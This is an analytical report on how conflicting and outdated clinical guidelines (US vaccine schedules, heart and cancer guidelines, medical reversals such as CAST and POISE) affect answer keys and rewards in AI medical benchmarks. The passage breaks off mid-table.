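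Conflicts of interest have also come up in this dispute. The American Academy of Family Physicians declined to endorse the 2017 US guideline, which lowered the threshold for diagnosing high blood pressure to 130/80. One of its objections was that the panel's chair had also led SPRINT, a large trial of intensive treatment on which the panel relied heavily. This conflict is intellectual rather than financial, so the ACC/AHA rule that keeps panel members with relevant industry ties from voting would not apply. But excluding everyone who has run a major trial would exclude many of the people who understand the evidence best.

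### Childhood vaccines: a split within one country

From 1995, the CDC and the AAP jointly published a childhood vaccine schedule. That ended after Robert F. Kennedy Jr. became Secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS) in 2025. The CDC had recommended vaccinating all children against 17 diseases, and on January 5, 2026, HHS cut that number to 11. Three weeks later, the AAP published its own schedule, which covers 18 diseases.

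The Los Angeles Times' *Pediatricians urge Americans to stick with previous vaccine schedule despite CDC's changes* (2026) compares the childhood vaccine schedules of the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) and the CDC. Both recommended vaccines against diseases such as measles, polio and whooping cough for all children. The AAP also recommended routine protection against hepatitis A and B, rotavirus, flu, COVID-19, meningococcal disease and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). The CDC's revised schedule recommended these only for certain high-risk groups or left the decision to families and their doctors.

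HHS's *CDC Acts on Presidential Memorandum to Update Childhood Immunization Schedule* (2026) gives two main reasons for the cut. A review of 20 wealthy countries found that the United States recommended more childhood vaccines than any of them, and public trust in health care had fallen. The announcement cites no new trial showing that any downgraded vaccine was unsafe or ineffective. The American Academy of Pediatrics responds in *AAP Releases Recommended Childhood and Adolescent Immunization Schedule for 2026* (2026) that recommendations should reflect the risks of disease and how health care works in the United States.

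Two countries can give different advice without either being wrong. Denmark, which vaccinates against 10 diseases, may be able to do without a vaccine that American children need, because fewer patients there miss tests or lose contact with a doctor.

One part of the split does concern how to interpret evidence. The AAP recommends two doses of the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which can cause cancer, starting between ages 9 and 12. The CDC's January schedule recommended one dose at 11 or 12. The Los Angeles Times reports that several recent studies have found that one dose protects as well as two. However, no HPV vaccine is licensed in the US for single-dose use. An evaluator who dismissed the whole federal schedule as political would overlook the evidence for a single dose.

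But politics and the choice of panel members explain much of the rest. The CDC had normally followed the advice of its Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP). In June 2025, Kennedy dismissed all 17 members, saying the committee had conflicts of interest, and began appointing replacements two days later. HHS then made the January cut without consulting even the new committee. It relied on an assessment by Tracy Beth Høeg and Martin Kulldorff, both known for publicly questioning COVID-19 vaccines. According to AMCP (2026), a professional association for managed-care pharmacy, HHS published the assessment itself, apparently without peer review.

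The AAP and other medical groups sued, and on March 16, 2026, a federal judge put the January schedule, the new appointments and the committee's votes on hold. The judge found that only 6 of the 15 members appeared to have meaningful experience with vaccines, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee* (2026). The ruling is preliminary, and it rests on how the government chose the panel and changed the schedule, not on a medical judgment about each vaccine. The judge's objection to the panel's lack of expertise shows that removing members over alleged conflicts does not by itself produce a better panel.

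The court order restored the CDC's June 2024 schedule, which matches the AAP's guidance, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Federal judge halts HHS, ACIP vaccine decisions* (2026). But on August 10, President Trump issued an executive order with a separate list of recommendations. The White House's *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026) again lists 11 diseases for universal vaccination and recommends replacing the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine with three separate shots once these are available. The AAP still recommends combined vaccines.

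The dispute is still open. In October, an appeals court judge said he could not tell what authority the March order was based on, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*. In December, Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.'s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen* reported that Kennedy had not seated replacements and that the CDC was taking nominations. Twenty-nine states and Washington, DC had rejected the federal guidance by March, according to CIDRAP's *The State of US Vaccine Policy* (2026), a commentary that welcomed the court's ruling. An instruction to follow US guidelines is therefore no longer clear, even for a common vaccine.

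### One newborn, five answer keys

Consider a healthy baby whose mother has tested negative for hepatitis B. A model advises giving the first dose of the vaccine within 24 hours of birth. A strict grader awards 1 point if the advice matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't:

| Reference | Recommendation for this baby | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AAP, January 2026 | Vaccinate at birth | 1 |
| CDC, January 2026 | Parents decide with a clinician | 0 |
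| CDC, restored by the court in March 2026 | Vaccinate at birth | 1 |
| White House, August 2026 | Parents decide with a clinician | 0 |
| NHS | First dose at eight weeks | 0 |

If the model had instead told the parents to decide with their doctor, it would have scored 0 with the AAP and 1 with the January CDC schedule, even though the baby and the evidence about the vaccine are the same in every row. The NHS row shows that guidelines can also disagree for reasons other than politics, since Britain gives a birth dose only to babies at higher risk, such as those whose mothers have the virus.

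Data on American births can help decide between these answers. HealthDay's *Fewer Newborns Are Getting The Hepatitis B Shot At Birth* (2026) describes a study of records for 1.3 million babies. About one pregnancy in ten had no record of a hepatitis B test, which would mean about 360,000 births a year nationwide. The researchers estimated that more than 640 of those babies have a mother who carries the virus without knowing it. An infected baby who doesn't get prompt protection has a 90 percent risk of lifelong infection.

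This is a strong argument for vaccinating all babies in a country where many mothers miss the test, but a weaker one for this baby, whose mother was tested. The vaccine would still protect the baby if the hospital recorded the result wrongly, and starting at birth makes children more likely to finish their doses on time.

The share of newborns vaccinated at birth fell from about 80 percent in 2020–2022 to under 66 percent by June 2026. The decline began in mid-2023, before Kennedy took office, so the federal changes can't explain all of it.

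### How AI evaluations handle disagreement

Most guideline benchmarks avoid the problem of disagreement by giving each question a single reference. In CPGBench, for example, the reference is whichever guideline the researchers used to write the conversation. If two guidelines conflict, the same reply can pass one test item and fail another, and the average score doesn't show this conflict.

HealthBench has a less obvious regional problem, since its criteria come from clinicians who have practised in many countries. Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025), in *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, translated its 5,000 conversations into Japanese and had GPT-4.1 answer them. The model scored 0.446, compared with 0.479 in English. They then asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the content suited Japan:

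| Gemini's verdict | Conversations | Rubric criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Applies directly | 4,106 | 1,956 |
| Needs adjustment | 716 | 2,855 |
| Does not apply | 133 | 189 |

Hisada and colleagues conclude that 82 percent of the conversations suit Japan, but only 39 percent of the criteria do. The figure for criteria is probably too low. The criteria in the table add up to 5,000, the number of conversations, while HealthBench has 48,562 individual criteria. Gemini therefore seems to have classified each conversation's criteria as a single set, so one foreign detail, such as an American telephone hotline, could put a dozen suitable criteria in the "needs adjustment" row. No Japanese clinicians checked the classifications.

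One criterion concerns how to use clobetasol, a powerful steroid, on the scalp without a doctor's supervision. The drug needs a prescription in Japan, so a model could earn points for advice that is inappropriate there.

In another case, GPT-4.1 suggested tofu and natto (fermented soybeans) as protein for a person with diabetes. The judge failed the answer partly because it left out foods such as cottage cheese and Greek yogurt. But the answer also left out a point the criterion required, that more protein helps people feel full, so regional mismatch explains only part of the lost credit.

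Newer evaluations have the same limitation. Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026), in *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models*, tested three models on five difficult cases with 184 criteria. They acknowledge that the criteria rely mostly on British and US guidance, which may not suit other health systems. Their judge models agreed with the clinicians' verdicts on 93 to 95 percent of the criteria, but this agreement can't reveal a regional mismatch because both applied the same rubric.

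*CancerGUIDE*, by Unell, Codella and colleagues, relies on guidelines from a single body, the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN). Cancer specialists annotated 121 lung cancer cases with the matching NCCN treatment pathways. This gives the benchmark a consistent reference, but a case can still have more than one right answer, because NCCN pathways often list several acceptable treatments at the same point. A grader who accepts only one of them will mark the other permitted choices wrong. *GUIDER* uses the term "path multiplicity" for a similar difficulty with reasoning steps, but in *CancerGUIDE* the treatments themselves differ.

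Unell and colleagues also use the consistency of a model's answers to help predict whether its recommendation is right, meaning that it matches the NCCN pathway. Given one right and one wrong recommendation, their predictor assigns higher confidence to the right one about 80 percent of the time. But a model could give the same answer every time on a question where European cancer specialists would choose another treatment, and its consistency would not show that the question is disputed.

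### Possible fixes

The simplest fix is to name a jurisdiction. MedGuideX includes only US guidelines for this reason, and Khattak and Townend told their models to follow NICE. Naming the source in the question is fairer than making the model guess it. But naming a country is often not specific enough, since the Task Force and the American Cancer Society disagree and both are American. An evaluator therefore has to name the body that issued the guideline, and often the date.

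The score then depends on that body's judgment. The CDC dropped its universal birth-dose recommendation in December 2025, so a benchmark tied to the CDC would have penalized advice to vaccinate every newborn from then until March 2026. An evaluator who chose the AAP instead would have had a more stable reference, but would also have taken a side on HPV doses, where the evidence is less clear.

Another option is to accept advice from any recognized body. This avoids penalizing a model for following the "wrong" guideline, but it can make a question almost useless. For a 52-year-old woman, mammograms every year, every two years or every three years would all pass. The evaluator also still has to decide which bodies to recognize, so the original dispute remains.

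Accepting a match with any guideline also causes a problem when a rubric scores each part of the advice separately. A model might recommend starting mammograms at 40, as the American College of Radiology does, and having them every three years, as the NHS does. Each part matches one body's guideline, but neither body recommends the combination. To prevent this, the grader would have to check that one body supports the whole plan.

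Training on conflicting references without naming them doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose half the cases reward vaccinating every newborn at birth and the other half reward leaving the decision to parents. If the cases otherwise look alike, each answer earns 0.5 on average, so the reward favors neither. The model may instead learn to predict the reference from irrelevant details, such as British spelling in the question.

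A rubric could also reward the model for explaining the disagreement. For the newborn, it could require the answer to state that the AAP recommends a dose at birth, that the White House list leaves the choice to parents, and that the vaccine protects against missed or mistaken test results. An answer that only matched one of the schedules would not give parents all of this information.

But this makes answers longer and harder to grade, and a model could earn the points with a stock sentence such as "guidelines differ, so ask your doctor". It could also make a poorly supported position look as credible as a well-supported one. To prevent both, the rubric would have to require answers to explain why the guidelines differ and give a recommendation for this baby. Someone must then decide which recommendation earns the points, which requires evidence about patients as well as a list of each body's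 recommendations.

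## Follow-up studies of how recommendations age

Guideline bodies also change their own advice. In US heart guidelines, one in five strong recommendations was not retained in the next revision. An AI model can therefore give bad advice by following an outdated guideline, or lose points for good advice when the answer key is outdated.

New evidence passes through up to three delays:

- **From trial to guideline:** a panel has to find the result, judge it and publish a new recommendation.
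- **From guideline to practice:** doctors have to learn about the recommendation and change what they do.
- **From guideline to AI system:** the new text has to reach the model, through its training data or a search tool. It also has to reach the answer key, which may happen much later.

### From trial to guideline

In 1992, Elliott Antman and colleagues measured the first delay for heart attack treatments. For each treatment, they pooled the results of randomized trials in a meta-analysis, adding one trial at a time in the order they came out. This gave them the earliest year in which the pooled trials could have shown a benefit. They compared that year with 30 years of advice in review articles and textbooks.

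The James Lind Library's *Systematic reviews of clinical trials* reports that most experts did not recommend thrombolytic drugs, which dissolve clots, until 13 years after pooled trials could have shown that they worked. For antiplatelet drugs such as aspirin, which stop clots from forming, the delay was 10 years. Some experts also kept recommending treatments that did nothing to prevent deaths or may have caused them.

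Cumulative meta-analysis benefits from hindsight, because hardly anyone was pooling trials in the 1970s. Repeating the analysis after every trial also raises the risk of a false positive. But the early finding for streptokinase, a clot-dissolving drug, was probably not a false positive. According to *Cumulative meta-analysis of therapeutic trials for myocardial infarction*, two very large trials in 1986 and 1988, with almost 29,000 patients between them, did not change what earlier trials had established.

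Modern panels search the literature systematically and seem to adopt new evidence faster. In *High-precision information retrieval for rapid clinical guideline updates*, Borchert, Wullenweber and colleagues (2025) looked at 22 treatments that German cancer guidelines added between 2022 and 2024. On average, recommendations came 1.7 years after publication of a phase III trial, a large trial that usually compares a new treatment with the standard one. When panels relied on smaller, earlier-phase trials, the average was 3 years. One recommendation came almost 12 years after the trial result was published, and a few came out before the results did.

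These averages probably understate the delay, because Borchert and colleagues could count only treatments that had reached a guideline. Their data would miss any good trial that every panel had overlooked. Only 12 of the 34 German guidelines were updated in those three years.

Part of the delay occurs before a guideline is published. In *Up‐to‐dateness of German patient versions of clinical practice guidelines*, the median time between a panel's literature search and the guideline's publication was 25 months, and the longest was 56. Unless the panel adds later studies separately, a guideline with the median delay leaves out the two years of research before its publication.

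*Differential research impact in cancer practice guidelines' evidence base* reports an average gap of 5.8 years between research and European cancer guidelines, and 8.4 years for British ones. This gap is the average age of the papers the guidelines cite. It doesn't measure how long panels take to adopt new research, because a panel may cite a 20-year-old trial that is still the best one.

### From guideline to practice

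The second delay is harder to measure. *Estimating the returns to United Kingdom publicly funded musculoskeletal disease research* puts it at about four years, but the researchers reused an approach from earlier studies and did not observe doctors directly.

People often say that research takes 17 years to reach practice. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* traces that number to a calculation from 2000 that added together delays from several separate studies. In April 2026, Alper, Dehnbostel and colleagues published a plan to test the 17-year figure in *Does It Really Take 17 Years for Clinical Trial Results to Reach Clinical Practice?*

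This delay affects AI models trained on patient records. The records document what doctors did, so a model can learn practices that guidelines had already dropped.

### How long recommendations last

Shekelle and colleagues, in *Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality clinical practice guidelines* (2001), checked 17 US guidelines that were still in circulation by surveying members of the original panels and searching for newer evidence. Seven guidelines needed a major update, six needed a minor one, three were still valid, and they could not reach a conclusion about the last. They estimated that a tenth of the guidelines were out of date after 3.6 years and half after 5.8 years, and they advised checking guidelines every three years.

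*Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier analysis in which guidelines from NICE in England lasted about as long, with a median of five years. The systematic reviews that panels rely on age at a similar rate. Across 100 reviews in *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date a survival analysis*, the conclusions lasted a median of 5.5 years, but significant new evidence appeared within two years for 23 percent.

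A guideline can need an update while most of its recommendations are still sound, so tracking individual recommendations better shows how quickly an answer key goes out of date. In a sample of 113 recommendations from four Spanish national guidelines, 92 percent were still valid after one year, 81 percent after three and 78 percent after four. New evidence reversed only one of them, on drug treatment for depression. More often, it changed how well the evidence supported the advice. An evaluator using a four-year-old answer key would therefore mark good answers wrong much less often than the 22 percent of recommendations that were out of date suggests.

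Checking the Spanish recommendations took 43 people almost 1,200 hours. The clinical experts and the methodologist agreed poorly about which new studies were important enough to justify an update.

Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) followed 619 Class I (strong) recommendations in 11 ACC/AHA heart guidelines. They looked up each one in the guideline's next edition:

| Fate in the next edition | Recommendations | Share |
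|---|---|---|
| Kept | 495 | 80.0% |
| Downgraded or reversed | 57 | 9.2% |
| Left out | 67 | 10.8% |

The share of recommendations that survived ranged from 15 percent in one guideline to 94 percent in another, and was higher when the evidence was stronger. Panels kept 90.5 percent of the recommendations supported by multiple randomized trials, 81.0 percent of those supported by one trial or observational studies, and 73.7 percent of those based on opinion. Evidence grades therefore give some indication of which recommendations will last, which is an argument for using them in a reward.

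Whether a later guideline keeps or drops a recommendation does not settle whether the recommendation was right. A panel may drop advice because it has become too obvious to print, or keep it because nobody has tested it. Even well-supported advice can become outdated when the rest of a patient's treatment changes, as with beta-blockers after a heart attack.

CPGBench accepts guidelines dating back to 2015. By these estimates, many of its older guidelines probably need at least a partial update.

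### Living guidelines

Some bodies now update recommendations one at a time instead of waiting to revise the whole document. *What could health technology assessment learn from living clinical practice guidelines?* describes how these "living" guidelines work. Staff search for new studies at frequent intervals, add them to the existing evidence, and update a recommendation when the evidence meets criteria they agreed on beforehand.

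COVID-19 was the first large test of rapid guideline updating. Australia's national taskforce could publish an update within days of a major study, according to *Care for adults with COVID‐19*. McFarlane and colleagues report that NICE searched for new evidence weekly and published updates an average of 29 days after deciding to make them. They followed 1,182 recommendations in 26 guidelines and found that the median recommendation lasted 739 days, but the median drug recommendation lasted only 335. An evaluator who built an answer key from NICE's COVID-19 drug recommendations would have found half of them changed or withdrawn within a year.

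COVID-19 treatment recommendations that drew on quantitative studies lasted a median of 205 days, compared with 354 days for those that relied on the committee's consensus. Neuman and colleagues found the opposite in cardiology, where recommendations based on opinion were the least durable. The difference is probably because COVID-19 researchers were running many trials of the same few treatments, so new results soon became available to test advice based on earlier trials. A recommendation can last a long time simply because nobody is studying the question.

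*How frequently should "living" guidelines be updated?* surveyed 33 people who work on Australia's living stroke guidelines. In 86 percent of their assessments, they wanted continual updating to go on, but they thought a topic needed monthly searches in only 5 percent. Many preferred a search every three, six or twelve months.

Money is a larger obstacle. *Developing the Society of Obstetric Medicine Australia and New Zealand (SOMANZ) Hypertension in Pregnancy Guideline 2023* reports that the guideline group wanted a living version, but that groups like it lack sustained funding for the staff and software. A 2026 guideline on constipation in children, from the European and North American societies for paediatric gastroenterology, also recommends a living approach. At a minimum, it calls for the societies to commission an update within three years and publish it within five.

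Living guidelines incorporate new trials sooner, but their text can change in any month, so delays in updating a benchmark's answer key matter more. Just to record which version of the text it uses, a benchmark needs something like the version control that Mutisya and colleagues propose.

### Testing models on conclusions that changed

In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) tested whether models recall old medical conclusions better than new ones. They used systematic reviews from Cochrane, an international network that updates many of its reviews. A language model turned each review's objective into a question and labelled its conclusion "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". In 512 cases, the label had changed between editions. In 2011, for example, Cochrane reviewers could not tell whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeat urinary infections in children.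 By 2019 they had concluded that the drugs may help a little.

The researchers asked eight models these questions without giving a date, and scored the same answers against the older verdicts and then against the latest ones. The scores are macro-F1, multiplied by 100:

| Model | Older verdicts | Latest verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.1 | 31.1 |
| Mistral 24B | 33.9 | 33.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.7 | 34.1 |
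| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.8 | 26.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.9 | 32.2 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 29.3 | 33.2 |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 35.9 | 33.1 |
| BioMistral 7B | 36.3 | 35.3 |
| Average | 32.6 | 32.3 |

Vladika and colleagues conclude that all the models rely on outdated knowledge, but the table supports this only weakly. Six models did better on the older verdicts, mostly by small margins, and Llama and OLMo did better on the latest ones. With three possible answers, random guessing would score about 33, so most of these models showed little knowledge of either verdict.

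Their stronger evidence comes from the full collection of 16,501 questions, where average scores were lower for every year after 2016 than for any year before. Most of the reviews came out before the models' training data ended in 2023, so the cutoff does not explain the decline. The researchers also found more mentions of older reviews than newer ones in OLMo's public training data. It may therefore take years for a new conclusion to be mentioned often enough for a model to learn it well, though questions from later reviews may also have been harder, which would lower scores too.

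### ConflictMedQA: rejecting altered advice

Another benchmark, ConflictMedQA, tests whether models can tell current advice from a version that contradicts it. To build it, Wu, Xu and colleagues (*Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, 2025) took 195 current recommendations from HIV and diabetes guidelines and wrote an "outdated" version of each, for example by changing an age limit or swapping one drug for another. A language model then worked each version into 11 patient scenarios, for 4,290 in total. Ten of the 11 include an added complication, such as a patient who had already diagnosed himself.

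GPT-4o endorsed 90 percent of the current recommendations but rejected only 40 percent of the altered ones. Its overall score of 65 percent was the highest of seven models, but a model that endorsed everything would have scored 50 percent. Many models also endorsed both versions of a recommendation, even though the two could not both be right.

These errors show that models tend to agree with plausible medical advice. They are not evidence that the models remember old guidelines, because the researchers invented the outdated versions. This tendency is still dangerous when a patient asks about something from an old leaflet.

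Wu and colleagues tried two remedies, retrieval and preference training. With retrieval, the model received the two most relevant current recommendations along with the scenario. With preference training, it was trained on pairs of responses to favour the one that endorsed the current version. Retrieval alone made Llama-3-8B contradict itself more often. Among the recommendation pairs where it endorsed at least one version, it endorsed both in 45 percent with neither remedy, 70 percent with retrieval alone, 43 percent with preference training alone, and 26 percent with the two together.

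The retrieval system contained the same 195 recommendations as the test, and the researchers trained the models until the models had memorized them. The experiment therefore shows that a developer can teach a model an update that someone has already identified, but not that the model will handle the next update.

### TempoMed-Bench: naming the year

Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, built a benchmark called TempoMed-Bench from real guideline revisions. They collected guideline papers from a public archive and used language models to link successive editions by the same organization on the same topic. They then extracted 721 differences between an older edition and the latest one, and wrote a multiple-choice question about each. The options are the latest recommendation, the older one, two wrong answers and "I don't know".

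When the question named the year of the latest guideline, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 were the most accurate, at about 71 percent. The researchers then changed the year to that of the older guideline, which made the older recommendation correct. Each model's accuracy fell to between 25 and 54 percent of its score on the latest guidelines. In their comparison with search tools, for example, GPT-5 without tools scored 79.7 percent on the latest guidelines and 37.7 percent on the older ones.

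One search tool raised GPT-5's score on older guidelines to 51.9 percent, while another lowered its score on the latest ones by three points. In one failure that Guan and colleagues examined, the system found the right guideline, but a web search also returned documents that conflicted with it.

### Why the results seem to clash

*Facts Fade Fast* and TempoMed-Bench appear to conflict mostly because their questions differ. Models appear to tend to give old answers in the first and new answers in the second.

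The Cochrane questions give no date, so they test a model's default answer. TempoMed-Bench names a year, so it also tests whether the model adjusts its answer to that year. A model that always gave the current recommendation, whatever the year in the question, would score 100 percent on the latest guidelines and zero on the older ones, even if it had also learned the older recommendations.

GPT-5 falls between these extremes. It picked the older recommendation 15 percent of the time when the question named the latest guideline and 37.7 percent of the time when the question named the older one. A model that ignored dates would pick that recommendation about equally often in both cases, so GPT-5 does use the date, though not reliably.

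The material also differs. Most of the guideline changes are concrete, such as a new drug or a different threshold, and models often get them right. Many of the Cochrane changes go from "not enough information" to a modest conclusion, and models barely beat guessing on either verdict. In addition, the "latest" edition of a guideline in TempoMed-Bench may date from 2008, so it has been available for training for years.

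Like Vladika and colleagues, Guan and colleagues found that models' accuracy declined steadily for newer guidelines, with no sudden drop at the training cutoff. Both groups suggest this is because newer text appears less often in the training data.

A model's score depends on which edition of the guidelines is used to grade it. GPT-5 chose the latest recommendation on 71 percent of these questions and the older one on 15 percent, so grading the same answers against the older editions would have lowered its score from 71 to 15 percent. These questions cover only advice that changed, so a typical benchmark score would move far less, but the model would lose points on exactly the answers where it was more current than the guidelines used to grade it.

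### A dated example: aspirin after a heart attack

Antman's dates show how this would work over time. Suppose a model had existed in the 1970s and recommended antiplatelet drugs such as aspirin after a heart attack as soon as the pooled trials supported them. One evaluator updates the answer key every year to match what most experts recommend, while another keeps using a key written in 1985.

| Year | State of the evidence and advice | Key updated yearly | Key from 1985 |
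|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Pooled trials could have shown a benefit | 0 | – |
| 1980 | Researchers publish the first meta-analysis | 0 | – |
| 1985 | Most experts still do not recommend routine use | 0 | 0 |
| 1986 | More than half of experts recommend it | 1 | 0 |
| 1990 | Routine use remains the majority advice | 1 | 0 |

The model loses the point for ten years under the better answer key, and for as long as the other key stays in use. If the score were also used as a training reward, each round of training before 1986 would make the model less likely to recommend a drug that works.

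The gap between a trial's publication and the guideline change is usually shorter now. At the German average of 1.7 years, a phase III trial published in January 2024 would change the guideline around September 2025. But a benchmark that copied the guideline in June 2025 would still mark an answer based on the trial as wrong in December 2026, almost three years after the trial was published.

### The case for waiting

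Guideline panels have good reason not to follow every new trial, because a single trial can be wrong by chance or its result may not hold in other hospitals. Doctors once kept the blood sugar of critically ill patients close to normal because earlier evidence, above all a 2001 trial at one Belgian hospital, suggested that this saved lives. Wu and colleagues point out that a much larger trial in 2009 found that the practice increased deaths. A model that adopted the 2001 result immediately would have given harmful advice for eight years.

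In the heart guidelines, panels later changed or dropped 19 percent of the strong recommendations based on one trial or on observational studies, compared with 9.5 percent of those based on multiple trials. Waiting for a second trial might therefore halve the risk of having to change or drop the advice, although the first group includes observational studies as well as single trials, and observational studies are usually weaker.

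Waiting harms patients when the treatment works. Thrombolytic drugs cut the odds of death by about 22 percent. If 10 in 100 patients would die without the drug, about 8 would die with it, so each year of delay would mean about two additional deaths for every 100 patients who went without it.

Waiting for a second trial protects patients, but the two years between a literature search and publication mostly do not, because the panel has already stopped looking systematically for new evidence. Caution about single trials cannot explain most of the 13-year delay with thrombolytic drugs, since several trials already agreed. Panels also don't always wait for a second trial. As Borchert and colleagues note, the American Society of Clinical Oncology recently updated its lung cancer guideline based on one phase III trial.

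To allow for the gap, an evaluator could change the rubric after a new trial so that, until the question is settled, it accepts an answer that gives the current recommendation, describes the trial accurately and explains whether other trials agree. A model could then mention the trial without losing points, and would not be rewarded for changing its advice after every new result. But someone would first have to notice new trials in every field the benchmark covers, which most guideline bodies lack the resources to do continuously.

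## Randomized trials that overturned standard practice

Sometimes a new trial contradicts a guideline so clearly that doctors have to give up the recommended treatment. In such a medical reversal, a better study finds that an established practice is harmful or no better than an older or lesser alternative. An AI model that advised against the practice before the trial would have been right, but its advice would have been scored as wrong for concordance with the guideline.

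Replacing a treatment with a better one is different from a reversal. Hospitals now usually treat a major heart attack by opening the blocked artery with a balloon and a stent, which has largely replaced clot-dissolving drugs. Earlier patients still benefited from the drugs, though less than patients benefit from the procedure today. After a reversal, earlier patients turn out to have taken a treatment's risks without benefit, or to have been made worse off by it.

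### Two counts of reversals

Prasad and colleagues (2013), in *A decade of reversal*, went through every original article that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010. They found 1,344 that concerned a medical practice and sorted them by whether the practice was new and how it performed:

| Result | New practice | Established practice |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the comparison | 756 (replacement) | 138 (reaffirmation) |
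| No better than the comparison | 165 ("back to the drawing board") | 146 (reversal) |
| Inconclusive | 60 | 79 |
| Total | 981 | 363 |

Among the 363 articles that tested an established practice, 40 percent reversed it and 38 percent reaffirmed it.

The same group later did a larger review that included only randomized trials. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) covered 15 years of the *Journal of the American Medical Association* and the *Lancet*, and the seven years of the *New England Journal* that followed the period covered by the first review. The group found 3,017 trials of a medical practice. They excluded 1,373 trials of practices not yet used outside research and 1,229 that tested established practices and had positive or inconclusive results, which left 415 possible reversals.

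For each of these, they looked for a systematic review that included the trial and dropped 19 reversals that a review refuted. The final list has 396 reversals, or 13 percent of all the trials and 24 percent of the 1,644 that tested an established practice. Two researchers classified each trial independently, and four physicians checked the list.

Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of the 396 reversals and were inconclusive about 109. No systematic review existed for the other 78. Almost half of the reversals therefore each depend mainly on a single trial.

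Many of the 396 practices may also never have appeared in a guideline. Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted a practice as established if a guideline recommended it or if they could show that people used it outside trials. One entry is wearable activity trackers for weight loss, which people can buy without asking a doctor. (The group with trackers lost less weight than the group without them.) When a peer reviewer asked whether this definition of an established practice was too permissive, Herrera-Perez and colleagues called it a fair point and conceded that use ranged from "some use to near total use".

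### Why the counts don't give an error rate for medicine

The 40 percent in the first review applies only to practices that researchers chose to test, in studies that one journal chose to publish, and researchers are more likely to test a practice they already doubt. When the review came out, Advisory Board (2013), a health care research company, reported that about 40 percent of current medical practices may be ineffective, which the review doesn't support.

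Suppose doctors use 1,000 practices, and researchers test only the 100 they doubt and find that 40 fail. The trial results would be the same whether the 900 untested practices were all sound, making 4 percent of the 1,000 wrong, or a third of the 900 would also fail, making 34 percent wrong.

Some ineffective treatments may also never be tested in a trial, because a company has little reason to test a product that already sells well. Only 9 percent of the 396 reversals came from trials funded only by industry, while 64 percent came from trials with no industry funding.

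Some of the reversals may themselves be mistakes. Herrera-Perez and colleagues generally counted a trial as negative if it missed its main goal, but a trial with an 80 percent chance of detecting a real benefit will fail to detect it one time in five. If researchers ran such trials of 100 practices that all worked, about 20 would look like reversals. Comparing trials with systematic reviews catches some of these errors, but only where other trials of the same practice exist.

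Individual reversals are more informative than the totals, because the reasoning behind each practice is on record, along with how the guidelines responded.

### Drugs that corrected the heartbeat and increased deaths

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. These patients are more likely to die suddenly. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide can suppress the extra beats, and doctors often prescribed drugs for this purpose, as Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) noted in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*. The doctors reasoned that because the extra beats predicted death, suppressing them should prevent deaths.

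That reasoning used the extra beats as a surrogate endpoint, although nobody had shown that suppressing them saved lives. A pilot study in the 1980s compared four drugs with placebo, but its 500 patients were too few to reveal an effect on deaths, according to a trial summary by the software company Veeva.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) was large enough. Its researchers first gave the drugs openly and adjusted the doses. According to 2 Minute Medicine, a site that summarizes medical studies, they then randomized only patients whose extra beats had fallen by at least 80 percent. Of these, 1,498 received encainide, flecainide or a matching placebo.

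After one year, 95 percent of the patients on placebo were alive, compared with 90 percent of those on a drug, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010). That is about five extra deaths for every 100 patients treated. Pratt and Moye's *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* reported that, in the preliminary results, deaths from irregular heartbeats were 3.6 times as common on the drugs as on placebo. Both drugs slow the electrical signals that coordinate the heartbeat, which in a scarred heart can set off a far more dangerous rhythm than the one being treated.

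The researchers randomized only patients whose surrogate had improved. The drugs changed the heartbeat as doctors intended, but more patients died on them. The researchers stopped both drugs and continued the trial as CAST-II with a third, moricizine. They ended that trial early too, after more patients died in the first two weeks on moricizine than without it.

Formal guidelines were still rare in the 1980s, so this practice was more a habit than a written recommendation. After the trial, the advice became explicit. The American College of Cardiology's summary advises against both drugs for patients with few or no symptoms after a heart attack, and Healio's *CAST Trial* describes a broader recommendation against drugs of this class in anyone with coronary artery disease. Doctors still use flecainide for some rhythm disorders in patients whose hearts are otherwise healthy.

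### Beta-blockers around surgery

Surgery triggers stress hormones that speed up the heart, raise blood pressure and make the heart work harder. Some patients have a heart attack during or soon after an operation. Beta-blockers slow the heart and lower blood pressure, so giving one before surgery seemed likely to protect patients.

The most striking evidence came from DECREASE, a group of Dutch trials. The first, published in 1999, enrolled 112 patients who were about to have surgery on major blood vessels and whose heart tests had shown poor blood flow. Within 30 days, 34 percent of the patients who did not take a beta-blocker had a heart attack or died of a heart problem, compared with 3.4 percent of those who did. A tenfold reduction is extraordinary for any heart drug, and a trial this small can easily exaggerate an effect. Even so, in 2007 the ACC/AHA strongly recommended beta-blockers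 for these patients.

POISE, a trial published in 2008, was about 75 times as large. Its researchers randomized 8,351 patients having surgery other than heart surgery to metoprolol, a beta-blocker, or placebo, starting a few hours before the operation. As Cheung (2023) summarizes in *POISE Trial*, the drug prevented heart attacks but increased strokes and deaths. The 30-day results were:

| Outcome | Metoprolol | Placebo | Difference per 1,000 patients |
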